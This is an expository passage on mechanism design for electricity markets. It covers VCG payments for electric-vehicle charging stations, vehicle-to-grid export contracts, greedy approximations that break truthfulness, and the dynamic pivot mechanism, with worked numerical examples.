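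The station divides the day into short steps. For each car it chooses a departure time dₙ and the energy uₙ[t] that the car draws in step t, which is negative when the car discharges. Some energy is lost on the way. With a transfer efficiency of η, the usual battery equation is

sₙ[t+1] = sₙ[t] + η uₙ[t] when charging, and sₙ[t+1] = sₙ[t] + uₙ[t]/η when discharging,

where sₙ[t] is the charge in the battery at the start of the step. This equation couples the steps. The cars also have to share the connection. If it can carry C kilowatts and a step lasts a quarter of an hour, then

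Σₙ uₙ[t] ≤ C/4 in every step.

A driver's cost under a given plan is

cₙ = αₙ(dₙ − τₙ)² + βₙ(qₙ − sₙ[dₙ])² + battery wear.

Because deviations are squared, large ones are disproportionately expensive. When βₙ is 10, leaving 1 kWh short costs a driver $10, and leaving 3 kWh short costs $90.

Four numbers are therefore enough to price every possible plan, but real preferences may not fit the formula. A driver who has to collect a child at half past five may be indifferent to delays up to that time but unwilling to accept any beyond it. No value of αₙ describes this preference, so the driver cannot send a fully honest report.

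### The payment

The station picks the plan that minimises the drivers' total cost plus the market cost of the energy. Write p·uₙ for the cost of car n's energy, added up over all steps at the price in each. Let cⱼ′ and uⱼ′ be the cost and energy of another car j in the best plan without car n. Driver n then pays

mₙ = p·uₙ + Σ(cⱼ − cⱼ′) + Σ p·(uⱼ − uⱼ′),

where both sums run over all the other cars. This is the Clarke payment from the general rule, with the station counted among "the others" because it buys the energy.

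The term p·uₙ covers what the station spends on energy for car n. The first sum is the harm to the other drivers, who may leave later, with less charge or with more battery wear because car n is there. The second sum is the change in what the station spends on energy for the other cars, which may, for example, have to charge in more expensive hours because of car n. Both sums can be negative if car n's battery helps the others.

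Suppose two cars plug in at four o'clock. Each needs 6 kWh, both drivers want to leave at five, and the connection can deliver only 6 kWh an hour. Energy costs $0.20 per kWh until five and $0.30 after that. An hour's delay costs driver A $30 and driver B $12, and neither will accept a partial charge. If we ignore losses and wear, it is best to charge A's car first and B's second, so that B leaves at six.

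B pays $1.80, the cost of its energy, because its presence does not affect A. A pays $13.80: $1.20 for its energy, $12 for B's delay, and $0.60 because B's energy now comes from the more expensive hour.

If drivers paid only for their energy, B could claim that a delay would cost $40. The station would then charge B first, which would save B the hour's wait and $0.60 on energy. Under VCG, the same claim would raise B's payment to $31.80, because A would have to wait. If B reported honestly, the payment and the delay would together cost B $13.80, so lying would leave B $18 worse off.

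When the connection has enough capacity for everyone, neither sum applies and each driver pays the market price of their own energy. Drivers pay more only when their charging interferes with someone else's.

### What follows from the proof

The general proof applies here, so reporting all four numbers honestly is a dominant strategy and the resulting plan is efficient. The proof requires an exact optimum, but El Amrani and colleagues approximate it because it is hard to compute a plan with yes-or-no decisions about which cars are still connected.

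El Amrani and colleagues also prove individual rationality, meaning that an honest driver is never worse off than with an uncharged car. This holds because the station could always leave car n uncharged.

That condition is easy to meet. In the simulations, βₙ is 10 for every driver, so a car that arrives 20 kWh short and stays uncharged costs its driver 10 × 20², or $4,000. A driver who paid several hundred dollars to charge would still be better off. A driver who could use a public fast charger would instead compare the payment with the price of charging there. El Amrani and colleagues note that the condition can be adapted to drivers with other options, but they prove it only for a driver who has none.

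The proof does not establish budget balance. The station's income after energy costs is the sum of the net harm each car does to the others. If cars could only charge, this sum could never be negative, because the others could keep their schedules after any one car left. The station can run a deficit only when cars discharge and so make the others better off.

### Five cars and 48 time steps

El Amrani and colleagues simulated five Nissan Leafs that plug in at 10 a.m. The station plans in 48 steps of 15 minutes, ending at 10 p.m. Each car has a 40 kWh battery, a transfer efficiency of 0.87, and can charge or discharge at up to 6.6 kW. Battery wear costs an estimated $0.13 per kWh, based on spreading the price of a new battery over the car's expected lifetime mileage.

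At full speed, the five cars would together draw 33 kW. The regular scenario limits the connection to 15 kW, so demand can reach 2.2 times capacity. The congested scenario limits it to 10 kW, so demand can reach 3.3 times capacity. Most results are averages over 20 runs, each with randomly drawn prices, departure times, charge levels and delay costs.

The day-ahead prices are from New England, on the 18 days between November 2023 and October 2024 with the most extreme temperature variations. On other days, prices varied too little for cars to profit from buying low and selling high. The departure times come from workplace charging records that Lee, Li and Low published in *ACN-Data* (2019), and the charge levels come from three other charging stations.

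The delay costs come from *Vehicle-to-grid and car sharing* (Suel, Xin and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed car-sharing users in Switzerland about hypothetical changes to their booking times and estimated that they valued an hour at between $23.50 and $37.20. These figures are a rough substitute for what the simulation needs, because moving a booking in advance is different from waiting beside one's own car at the end of a working day, and survey answers may differ from what people would actually accept.

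### When cars discharge and when they wait

On 17 January 2024, a day with marked price swings, energy cost between $0.13 and $0.22 per kWh. The $0.09 difference is less than the $0.13 wear cost, so selling energy back to the grid would have lost money. El Amrani and colleagues report three cases for that day.

| Power limit | Wear cost per kWh | Average delay | Average energy discharged |
|---|---|---|---|
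| 15 kW | $0.13 | none | none |
| 15 kW | $0.03 | none | 5.0 kWh |
| 10 kW | $0.13 | 24 minutes | none |

Cheaper batteries make discharging worthwhile, but not enough to justify keeping drivers waiting. Even without battery wear, keeping a car connected for another hour could earn at most about $0.60, while drivers wanted $31 on average for the delay. Dividing the delay costs by ten did not change this result. In these simulations, drivers wait because the station cannot charge everyone in time, and the savings from flexible departures appear to grow as the power limit falls below 15 kW.

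The experiments on misreporting and payments all use the 10 kW limit, where drivers have the most to gain from charging ahead of others. El Amrani and colleagues say that a well-planned station should be this congested only during a temporary fault. The data from *ACN-Data* support this. One of its two sites, a garage at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had 54 ordinary chargers and a capacity of 150 kW. Lee, Li and Low calculated that 60 kW would have met all demand every day in their data. This assumes perfect foresight and ignores bottlenecks in the garage's wiring, but it suggests how much slack there is when cars stay all day and need only a few hours of charging.

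### Exaggeration and the value of honest reports

Without payments, a driver at the congested station gains by overstating their delay cost if the other drivers' reports stay the same. Under VCG, a driver who asks to leave earlier or reports a higher delay cost pays more on average, as expected when such requests delay other cars.

In a separate experiment, El Amrani and colleagues compared a station that knows every driver's delay cost, αₙ, with one that knows only the average. Both stations know the drivers' other preferences. With the survey data, knowing the individual delay costs reduced total costs by only 0.15%. Most drivers in these data had delay costs between 30 and 34, so total costs depended little on which drivers waited.

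They then built a more varied dataset by scaling up half of the entries, to a mean of 62, and setting the other half to zero. Knowing individual delay costs now reduced total costs by 33.95%.

The results differ so much because the choice of which driver to delay matters more when the drivers' costs are further apart. If an hour's delay would cost one driver $30 and the other $34, choosing at random costs $32 on average, while delaying the driver with the lower cost costs $30. If the figures are $0 and $62, choosing at random costs $31 on average, while delaying the driver with the lower cost costs nothing.

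The 33.95% is therefore what eliciting preferences can be worth when half the drivers do not mind waiting at all, not an estimate for any real station. The 0.15% may be too low, because real drivers probably differ by more than a few dollars an hour. Suel and colleagues found that work trips, trips with other people and morning-peak trips were harder to move, and many workplace drivers have such constraints on some days but not others. Neither figure includes the value of knowing when drivers want to leave or how much charge they need, which is likely to matter more.

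### Who ends up paying whom

On average, the simulated station took in more than it spent on energy. Discharging is rarely worthwhile at current battery wear costs, so cars seldom help each other and mostly hinder each other, which produces a surplus for the station. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a future station where batteries are cheap and cars discharge often. The size of the payments also depends on the severe congestion and on the very high βₙ, which El Amrani and colleagues describe as an artificial choice.

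In one constructed case, the station pays a driver $104. The car arrives fully charged, needs no energy, and lets the station use its battery to charge the others. At the highest price on 17 January, a full 40 kWh battery holds less than $9 worth of energy. Most of the $104 presumably reflects the delays and shortfalls that the other drivers avoid.

Drivers might object to a payment that exceeds the price of their energy. El Amrani and colleagues therefore compared their plan with a station that charges all cars in parallel from the start and bills them at market prices. Drivers did better on average under the optimised plan, even after the VCG payment, and their advantage grew with congestion. This comparison is more informative than the one with an uncharged car, but the result is a simulated average, so an individual driver could still do worse. It also relies on the same βₙ, which makes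 any shortfall under the simple plan look extremely costly.

### Drivers who do not know when they will leave

The guarantee assumes that drivers know their own preferences, but *ACN-Data* gives reason to doubt this. Lee, Li and Low took what drivers entered in an app and three predictions based on past behaviour, and compared each with what the drivers then did. The drivers' entries were the least accurate for both the length of the stay and the energy used, at both sites.

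At Caltech, the stay lengths that drivers entered had an average error of 25.8%. The error was 20.4% when each driver's past average was used instead, and 15.9% with a statistical model fitted to each driver. This measure divides the gap between the estimate and the outcome by the sum of the two, so an error of 25.8% means one is about 1.7 times the other. For energy, the drivers' error was 27.6% and the model's was 14.4%.

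Lee, Li and Low attribute this partly to a lack of incentives. During the test period, drivers at Caltech paid $0.12 per kWh whatever departure time they entered, so they had little reason to estimate it carefully. VCG payments would give them a reason, but they might still not know when a meeting will end. If driver A in the earlier example reports a departure time of five, pays $13.80 and then stays until seven, B has waited an hour unnecessarily.

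Practical systems let drivers change their plans. *Adaptive Charging Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes the system at Caltech, where drivers can update their departure time and energy request throughout the session. El Amrani and colleagues' mechanism collects one report from each driver before it makes the schedule. Its proof does not cover drivers who can revise a report after seeing their schedule.

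The Caltech system also shows that a station may know less about the cars than the model assumes. The standard for communication between charger and car does not let the station read the battery's charge. The station can set only an upper limit on the current, and the car may draw less. This matters little for a car that only charges, because the driver can state how many kilowatt-hours they want. But a driver whose car may discharge could claim a fuller battery than it has. This is the same false claim of capacity as in the two-battery market, and it needs the same remedy, a bill for the missing energy.

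### Cars that arrive at different times

In the simulation, all five cars are present when the station makes its plan. At real workplaces, arrivals peak in the morning but continue through the day, so a station has to start charging the first cars before it knows which others will come. It cannot calculate exactly what an early car costs the later ones until the day is over. Drivers may also be able to gain by choosing when to plug in, since plug-in time is not one of the four numbers that the proof covers.

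In *CONSENT*, Sen, Talusan and colleagues (2026) propose a different procedure for an office building whose cars arrive one by one. A driver plugs in and requests a departure time and a charge level. The building then offers a short menu that includes the original request and some cheaper options with a later departure or a lower charge. It prices the options by simulating many ways the rest of the day could go and estimating how much the driver's participation would raise or lower the building's costs. This resembles the VCG comparison with and without a bidder, but it uses expected costs and leaves out the other drivers' inconvenience, which VCG would count.

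In simulations with data from a commercial building and a car manufacturer, the menus reduced the building's costs by more than 3.5% compared with optimised charging without negotiation. Drivers paid 22% less than the utility's retail rate. Sen and colleagues state that the procedure is strategy-proof and stays within budget. Their proof of strategy-proofness covers drivers who claim an earlier departure or a higher charge than they need, but not every possible misreport.

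*Price-Based Distributed Scheduling of Flexible Demands in Energy Communities* (2026) sets simple price thresholds for households that share renewable energy. It proves that members do not lose by joining and that the community covers its costs, but gives up the guarantee of truthful reporting in exchange. It assumes that members take prices as given and report their charging deadlines truthfully, and it leaves to future work the design of prices that would give members a reason to report deadlines truthfully.

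## Electric-vehicle fleets offering half-hourly export contracts

The cars at the charging station hardly ever discharged, but Shamash and Fan (2023), in *Contract design for V2G smart energy trading*, consider fleets that charge when power is cheap and sell their surplus during peak hours. The buyer is a platform acting for a local grid, and a seller can be anything from a bus company to a single private car. Shamash and Fan argue that earlier VCG proposals for car batteries ignored how a sale in one period affects sales in others. Their Hour Scheduling mechanism is meant to account for this and still run quickly.

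The mechanism is claimed to make honest bidding a dominant strategy, to pay no fleet less than it bid, and to produce a schedule that reaches at least about half of the best possible efficiency. Small examples contradict the claims about honest bidding and efficiency, and the claim about payments holds only if the platform departs from the written rules.

### How the platform chooses contracts

The mechanism divides the day into 48 half-hours and groups them into peaks and valleys of demand. Each offered contract states a half-hour, a quantity and a penalty for failing to deliver. The fleet attaches a bid, which should be the lowest payment it would accept.

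1. It collects each fleet's offers for the half-hours of each peak.
2. For each half-hour, it finds the cheapest set of offers that covers expected demand. It then gives every offer a potential payment, equal to the bid that would have been in this set if the fleet making the offer had been absent.
3. It ranks the half-hours that still have uncovered demand by their largest margin, which is payment minus bid.
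4. In the half-hour at the top of the ranking, it accepts the lowest bid.
5. It removes the same fleet's other offers of that energy in the same peak.
6. It returns to step 3.
7. At the end, it pays each accepted contract the amount calculated in step 2.

Step 5 prevents the double sale that occurred when the two-battery market held separate auctions at the same time. Step 3 is a rough substitute for optimising the whole day. When a half-hour has a large margin, its next-best offer is much worse, so it gets priority for the cheap battery. The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the most attractive step available and never revises it.

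### Bids that include the risk of default

A fleet may fail to deliver because a bus returns late or a driver needs the car. Let c be the cost of attempting the contract, p the probability of delivering, and f the penalty. If the platform pays P, the fleet's expected profit is

P − c − (1 − p)f.

The lowest acceptable payment, and so the honest bid, is

b = c + (1 − p)f.

With one half-hour and one contract to fill, the mechanism is a second-price auction with sellers instead of buyers, so honest bidding is a dominant strategy. The formula for b assumes that a fleet keeps the payment when it defaults and pays the penalty out of it. If the platform paid only on delivery, the honest bid would be (c + (1 − p)f)/p.

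The platform can also use a bid to estimate reliability. If c is not negative, then b is at least (1 − p)f, so

p ≥ 1 − b/f.

Shamash and Fan's numerical example implies a penalty of 50 pence per kW, the unit they use for all quantities. A bid of 10 pence then means that the fleet will deliver with a probability of at least 80%. If 4 of the 10 pence cover ordinary costs, the probability is 88%. The platform in the example needs 35 kW and accepts contracts for 20, 14 and 16 kW, at bids of 10, 6 and 9 pence. These total 50 kW, of which it can expect at least 41 kW.

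The bound fails if fleets bid below their true costs, because an unreliable fleet then looks reliable. It can also fail when costs are negative, which can happen when the wholesale price falls below zero and fleets are paid to charge. A fleet with a cost of −2 pence and a 90% chance of delivering would honestly bid −2 + 5 = 3 pence, and the platform would conclude that it delivers at least 94% of the time.

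The size of the penalty also affects who wins. Suppose one fleet has a cost of 8 pence and delivers 98% of the time, while another has a cost of 5 pence and delivers 90% of the time. With a penalty of 50 pence, their honest bids are 9 and 10, so the more reliable fleet wins. With a penalty of 20 pence, the bids are 8.4 and 7, so the cheaper fleet wins. The ranking is right only if the penalty equals what a missing unit costs the platform. Billing the seller for replacement energy served the same purpose in the two-battery market.

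Shamash and Fan propose a second mechanism for shortfalls on the day. It pays connected cars for the energy they have available and the energy they export, with no penalty for default, so a fleet may prefer to hold energy back for it. Shamash and Fan suggest adjusting a constant in the mechanism's payment formula to make holding back less attractive. As long as the second mechanism offers some profit, an honest bid in the first has to include the profit the fleet gives up, which the fleet has to guess.

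### Simulated days with six and eight fleets

The main simulation uses wholesale prices from 2 August 2023. Each fleet has 20 vehicles, each with about 100 kW to sell in every peak, and the platform needs 3,000 kW in each half-hour. Every fleet bids what it paid for its energy plus 3 pence per kW for battery wear, taxes and other costs. The platform's profit is what it saves by not buying at the wholesale price.

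| | Six fleets | Eight fleets |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted contracts | 500 | 621 |
| Platform's profit for the day | £1,415 | £1,915 |
| All fleets' profit for the day | £150 | £83 |
| Platform's profit per kW | 2.6p | 2.8p |
| Fleets' profit per kW | 0.27p | 0.12p |

With two more fleets, the average fleet's profit falls from £25 a day to about £10, and the platform gains. Shamash and Fan also conclude that competition makes the allocation more efficient. The evidence for this is weak because the second simulation has a third more vehicles and neither result is compared with the best possible schedule. On two other days with six fleets, the platform made £240 and £75, and the fleets together made £41 and £40.

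The profits depend on optimistic assumptions about the batteries. The figures for six fleets imply sales of about 55,000 kW over the day, or about 460 kW per vehicle. Even if each kilowatt is sustained for only half an hour, each vehicle exports about 230 kWh a day, nearly six times the capacity of the 40 kWh cars in the charging-station simulation. In that simulation, battery wear cost $0.13 per kWh, or roughly 10 pence. The platform and fleets here make a combined profit of less than 3 pence per kW, so wear on that scale would make the average trade unprofitable.

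All fleets in the simulations bid honestly, so the results do not test whether honesty is their best strategy.

### Two readings of the payment rule

Shamash and Fan argue for honest bidding in a single half-hour, then extend the argument to the whole day in a few sentences. They reason that because the algorithm fills the most profitable half-hours first, honest bids give a fleet the best chance of winning its most profitable contract. This overlooks how a bid affects the order in which the platform fills the half-hours.

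The two-battery market, where each seller can deliver one unit in one slot and the grid charges 12, is small enough to check. With honest bids and no risk of default, step 2 produces these figures:

| Offer | Bid | Potential payment | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, slot 1 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| A, slot 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| B, slot 1 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| B, slot 2 | 10 | 5 | −5 |

B's potential payment in slot 1 is 4 because A's bid of 4 would be the lowest there without B. A has the largest margin, 5 in slot 2, so the platform accepts A there and removes A's offer for slot 1. B's bid is now the lowest in slot 1, so the platform accepts it. This is the efficient schedule, but B receives 4 for a delivery that costs it 6. B would have done better by bidding 13 in both slots and selling nothing.

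This follows the rules as written, because step 6 returns to step 3, not step 2, and step 7 pays the amounts from step 2. But it contradicts Shamash and Fan's claim that an accepted contract always receives at least its bid. They may have intended the platform to recalculate payments after each acceptance, counting only the offers that remain.

With recalculated payments, A still sells in slot 2 for 10 and makes a profit of 5. A's offer for slot 1 is then removed, so the only alternative to B there is the grid, and B receives 12. Nobody loses money, but A can now gain by lying. Suppose A quotes 13 for slot 1 instead of 4. B's margin in slot 1 becomes 12 − 6 = 6, which is larger than A's margin of 5 in slot 2, so the platform places B first. B's offer for slot 2 is then removed, so A competes only with the grid there and receives 12 instead of 10. A's profit rises from 5 to 7.

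Any quote above 11 for slot 1 has this effect. A delivers in the same slot as before, at the same cost, and gains only because the platform sets its payment after B has left the market. Honest bidding is therefore not a dominant strategy under either reading. When both bid honestly, the exact VCG mechanism chooses the same schedule and pays A 12 and B 11.

### How far the greedy schedule can fall short

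Shamash and Fan do not prove that the schedule is at least half as efficient as the best one, and a market with three sellers and five slots is a counterexample. Each seller can deliver one unit. In slots 1, 2 and 3, every seller has a cost of 2. Only seller A can deliver in slot 4, and only seller B can deliver in slot 5, each at a cost of 11. The grid charges 12 in every slot.

The best schedule uses the three sellers in the first three slots and the grid in the other two, at a total cost of 30. But the margin in each of the first three slots is zero, because several sellers make the same bid there, while in slots 4 and 5 it is 12 − 11 = 1. The platform therefore uses A in slot 4 and B in slot 5, which leaves only C for the first three slots. C fills one of them and the grid fills the other two, so the total cost is 11 + 11 + 2 + 12 + 12 = 48.

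Buying everything from the grid would cost 60, so the best schedule saves 30 and the greedy one saves 12, or 40% as much. Recalculating the payments makes no difference. With ten sellers, ten cheap slots and nine slots like the last two, the greedy schedule saves 19% as much as the best one.

The platform could avoid the problem in this example by optimising exactly. When all contracts are the same size, as they roughly are in the simulations, matching vehicles to half-hours is an assignment problem, which computers solve exactly and quickly even for thousands of vehicles. The platform could then compute exact VCG payments too. The optimisation is harder when contracts differ in size. Covering 35 kW from offers of 20, 14, 16 and 9 kW, for example, is a version of the knapsack problem, and exact methods can become too slow as the number of offers grows.

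### Clarke payments on an approximate schedule

Another possible repair keeps the greedy schedule and replaces the payment rule with Clarke payments. In the five-slot market, the greedy schedule without A would have a total cost of 49. With A, the total cost is 48, of which the other sellers and the grid account for 48 − 11 = 37. A therefore receives 49 − 37 = 12 and makes a profit of 1.

If A hides its ability to deliver in slot 4, the platform still uses B in slot 5, but A and C now both serve cheap slots, and the total cost falls from 48 to 39. A still receives 12, because the other bidders' costs still total 37. A's own cost falls from 11 to 2, so its profit rises by 9, the full amount of the saving, to 10.

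In *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, Nisan and Ronen (2011) show why this happens. As in the general proof, a bidder's payoff rises and falls one for one with the total value of the chosen schedule, whatever algorithm chooses it. But if the algorithm sometimes misses the best schedule, the fourth step of the proof fails, and a bidder that knows how to steer the algorithm to a better schedule profits by doing so.

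When only one bidder lies, a profitable lie therefore also improves the schedule as measured by the others' reports. But several bidders may try to correct the algorithm at once, each guessing what the others will do, and their false reports can then lead to a worse schedule than honest reports would.

Using an approximate allocation can also make honest bidders lose money. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham give an example with two items, a and b, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*. Red bids 10 for a, Green bids 19 for both, and Blue bids 8 for b. A greedy auction ranks bids by their average per item, which is 10 for Red and 9.5 for Green. Red therefore gets a, Green is rejected because a is taken, and Blue gets b. Without Red, Green would have won both items, so Red's Clarke payment is 19 − 8 = 11, for an item it values at 10.

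Lehmann and colleagues fix this by charging each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. Red then pays 9.5 and Blue pays nothing. They prove that this rule is truthful if each bidder wants only one particular set of items, so it could work for vehicles that can each deliver in only one half-hour. But a battery that could deliver in any of several half-hours does not meet that condition, and they prove that for such bidders there may be no payment rule that makes the greedy method truthful.

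The proof needs only two bidders. Red bids 10 for a. Green values b at less than 10, values both items together at more than b, and has no use for a alone. The greedy rule gives Green both items if it reports more than 20 for them, and only b if it reports less. In a truthful mechanism, Green's report cannot change the price of either option, because Green would otherwise choose the report that made the option cheapest. Let D be the extra price for both items instead of b alone.

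- If Green values b at just under 10 and both at just over 20, it gets both. The second item adds about 10 to its value, so honesty is optimal only if D is at most 10.
- If Green values b at 0 and both at just under 20, it gets only b. Both items would add almost 20, so honesty is optimal only if D is at least 20.

No price meets both conditions.

### Optimising exactly over a fixed range

VCG payments still give bidders no reason to misreport if the platform limits in advance which schedules it will consider and then finds the exact best one among them. Nisan and Ronen call such an algorithm maximal in its range. The proof is the ordinary VCG proof with a smaller set of feasible schedules. The platform gives up some efficiency by excluding better schedules, but no bidder can make it choose one of them by changing a report.

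The restriction on which schedules are considered has to be set before the bids are submitted. A greedy algorithm also examines only a few schedules on any given day, but the bids determine which ones, so A could bring the cheaper schedule into consideration in the five-slot market by hiding an offer.

Nisan and Ronen prove that in auctions of several different items, where bidders may have any values for combinations, VCG payments are truthful essentially only if the algorithm always picks the best schedule in its range, the set of schedules it can output. Suppose that for some reports the algorithm picks another schedule even though schedule y, which is also in its range, would be better. Some other set of reports does lead to y. If the bidders switch one at a time from those reports to ones that place an enormous value on their own part of y, a truthful mechanism must keep choosing y,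 since otherwise some bidder could gain by lying. If they then switch one at a time to the reports for which y was not chosen, the same reasoning keeps the algorithm at y, which contradicts the assumption.

If a limited range leaves out one way of dividing the items, bidders could each want exactly their part of that division. The platform could not then satisfy them all, even though no two of them want the same item. For a class of problems in which the platform minimises cost, Nisan and Ronen show that a truthful mechanism with VCG payments is either exactly optimal or can be arbitrarily far from optimal. Their theorem assumes that every alternative to a given schedule could become arbitrarily expensive. It does not cover a platform that can always buy from the grid at 12, which limits how much a suboptimal schedule can cost.

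Some restrictions on the outcomes an auction considers lose little value. *Inference Auctions* (Harris, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies a provider of language models whose customers bid to have their requests processed sooner. Requests that begin with the same text run faster one after another, so the auction considers only orders that keep such groups together. Among these, it finds the exact best order by sorting groups by their average bid, and it charges VCG payments. This order yields at least half of the maximum possible value. The value of a request falls steadily from the front of the queue to the back, so an order and its reverse together yield the sum of all the bids, which no single order can exceed. Reversing an order keeps the groups together, so the auction considers both, and the better one yields at least half that sum. In experiments, the auction achieved about 80% of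 the value of an unrestricted order, but the unrestricted order made average delays up to twelve times as long.

Harris and colleagues also point out that the provider would sometimes have to pay customers if it removed a customer's requests to calculate what the others would have gained without that customer. Removing the requests changes the groups, and therefore the range. Harris and colleagues avoid this by leaving the requests in place and setting the customer's bids to zero.

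A platform may be reluctant to ignore a better schedule found by another method. *Boost+* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in assembling blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Its standard algorithm searches a set of candidate blocks that does not depend on the bids, but outside algorithms may submit better ones. When an outside block can win, the proof of truthful bidding covers only transactions that do not conflict with any others. In tests on past transactions, the standard algorithm found the best block in 53.2% of cases, so using it alone would often have meant accepting a worse block.

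For auctions of many identical units, fast algorithms can come as close to the optimum as desired, but *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (2014) notes that combining approximation algorithms with VCG payments does not in general give a truthful mechanism. According to *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2009), a fast algorithm that picks the best allocation from a set fixed in advance can guarantee half of the maximum value in these auctions, but no more. If the platform instead fixes a set of lotteries over allocations and finds the exact best one, it can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. Honest reporting then maximises a bidder's expected payoff, which is a weaker guarantee than maximising the payoff for every draw.

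### The charging station's solver

The charging station has the same difficulty. Each car departs at one of 49 possible times, so five cars have 49⁵, or about 280 million, combinations of departure times. In the worst case, an exact method would have to solve a separate optimisation problem for each combination. *Scheduling the Charge of Temporally Flexible Electric Vehicles* (El Amrani, Horel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an iterative method that plans each car separately and penalises plans that together overload the connection. In the paper's comparisons, the method's plans cost on average 2.4% more than the optimum.

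The guarantee of truthfulness does not apply to the iterative method, because the method does not optimise exactly over a range of plans fixed in advance. Nisan and Ronen's result does not establish whether drivers would report truthfully here, since it concerns bidders with arbitrary values and drivers report only four numbers. But a driver's payoff still depends on the total cost of the plan, so if a false report leads the solver to a plan with a lower total cost, counting the driver's true costs, the driver gains the whole difference.

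A driver can gain by misreporting at most the difference in cost between the solver's plan and the best plan, because no report can produce a plan better than the best one. If the best plan costs $200 and the solver's costs 2.4% more, the limit is $4.80. That is small for the station as a whole, but if five drivers bear $40 each, it is 12% of one driver's costs. The 2.4% is an average, so the gap may be larger on some days.

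Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2002), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, turn this reasoning into a guarantee for auctions of a single good. Their algorithm ensures that the best total value, V, is never more than 1 + ε times the value it finds. A lie can therefore gain at most

V − V/(1 + ε) = εV/(1 + ε).

With ε at 1%, a bidder can gain at most just under 1% of the total value by lying. The platform can make ε as small as it likes, but computing time grows in proportion to 1/ε. Kothari and colleagues note that their bound covers only the liar's gain, not the efficiency lost when bidders lie. They expect bidders who know little about the others' strategies to gain little by lying.

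That seems plausible for a driver plugging in at work, who would need to know the other drivers' reports and how the solver responds to them. It is less reassuring for a fleet operator that bids every day and can learn from the results.

The station could also restore the full guarantee by limiting the set of outcomes it considers. If it allowed departures only at four fixed times, five cars would have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations of departure times, and it could solve the remaining charging problem exactly for each. Drivers who wanted to leave between those times would have to adjust, and their losses might exceed the 2.4% that the station now loses.

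### Letting bidders correct the algorithm openly

Nisan and Ronen propose a way for the platform to keep using a good but imperfect algorithm. A bidder has reason to lie only to help the algorithm find a better schedule, so their second-chance mechanism lets bidders suggest improvements while reporting truthfully. Each bidder reports its type and may also submit an appeal, a small program that suggests a different set of inputs. The platform runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each suggestion, and compares the resulting schedules using the original reports. It adopts the best schedule and bases the VCG payments on it.

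In the five-slot market, A would report its costs honestly and ask the platform to rerun the algorithm without A's offer for slot 4. The second run finds an allocation that costs 39 instead of 48, so the platform adopts it, and A earns the 10 it would have earned by lying. If the suggestion had led to a worse allocation, the platform would have ignored it, whereas a lie would have cost A money. When everyone is honest, the final allocation is never worse than the one the algorithm finds without suggestions.

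Nisan and Ronen prove that allowing appeals makes honesty feasibly dominant, meaning that the bidder knows of no situation in which another action would serve it better. This is a weaker property than dominance in the usual sense. Their simplest proof covers bidders who study the algorithm but not the appeals that others might submit, so a bidder who could predict those appeals might still benefit from lying. The platform also has to run the algorithm once more for each appeal and set a time limit on the appeals.

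Sanghvi and Parkes (2004), in *Hard-to-Manipulate VCG-Based Auctions*, require only that finding a useful lie be computationally hard. Nisan and Ronen had reservations about this kind of protection because hardness results typically concern the worst case. A useful lie may still be easy to find on an ordinary day, and a fleet that bids in every peak has many chances to find one.

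## A shared facility whose users learn their values over time

A facility in daily use has to be scheduled before all the relevant information is available, because its users learn what they need over time. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends VCG payments to this setting. It begins with a simpler case in which users know their values from the start.

The facility completes one task per period. Suppose three users have one task each, worth 10, 6 and 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, each period of delay reduces a task's value by a tenth. Total value is highest if the tasks run from most to least valuable, which gives 10 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 3 = 17.83.

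Without the first user, the other two would each move up one period, and their tasks would be worth 6 + 0.9 × 3 = 8.70 instead of 7.83. The first user therefore pays 0.87. The second user delays only the third, which reduces the value of the third user's task, measured in the second period, from 3 to 2.70, so the second user pays 0.30. The third delays nobody and pays nothing. Each user pays in the period when the facility does its task.

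An auction for a single slot would charge the first user 6, the value of the second user's task. That price would be right if the second user had no other chance to run the task, but here the second user only has to wait one period.

Separate second-price auctions in each period would also give the first user a reason to lie, as they did in the two-battery market. The first user would gain 10 − 6 = 4 by bidding honestly, but if it bid 2, it would go last, pay nothing and gain 0.81 × 10 = 8.10. When users pay only for the delay they impose on others, the first user gains 9.13 by going first and has no reason to wait.

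### New information in every period

In Bergemann and Välimäki's general model, each bidder privately learns its current type at the start of every period and reports it. The platform then chooses an action for that period, such as whose task to do. A bidder's next type may depend on its current type and on the action, but not on other bidders' types. The platform knows how likely each next type is, given the current type and the action, but it doesn't observe the types.

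Three quantities describe what a bidder adds from the current period onwards:

- W is the highest expected total value that all bidders can reach, with each future period discounted by the factor δ.
- W₋ᵢ is the highest expected total that the others could reach without bidder i.
- Mᵢ = W − W₋ᵢ is bidder i's marginal contribution.

The flow marginal contribution, mᵢ, is the part of Mᵢ that arises in the current period. If a prime marks next period's quantities and E stands for the expected value given the chosen action,

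mᵢ = Mᵢ − δE[Mᵢ′].

The dynamic pivot mechanism chooses the efficient action, a*, and charges each bidder the amount that leaves it with exactly mᵢ:

pᵢ = vᵢ(a*) − mᵢ.

In the three-user example, the second user's marginal contribution is 17.83 − 12.70 = 5.13 at the start. All of it arises in the second period, when the user gains 6 − 0.30 = 5.70, which is worth 5.13 when discounted to the start.

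The payment has the same form as the Clarke payment. Let Rᵢ(a) be what the others gain from action a in this period, plus δE[W₋ᵢ′], the discounted total they could expect afterwards if bidder i then left. The payment is

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − Rᵢ(a*).

The bidder pays for how the current action affects the others, both now and in the future. If the bidder stays and interferes with them again, it pays for that later.

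### Why honest reporting is still optimal

The proof assumes that the other bidders report honestly. Because future payoffs are discounted and bounded, it is enough to show that a bidder cannot gain from one false report followed by honest ones. Suppose the false report leads the platform to choose action a.

1. Bidder i's payoff is vᵢ(a) − pᵢ + δE[Mᵢ′]. The last term is there because an honest bidder receives its marginal contribution from the next period onwards.
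2. Substituting the payment gives vᵢ(a) + Rᵢ(a) − W₋ᵢ + δE[Mᵢ′].
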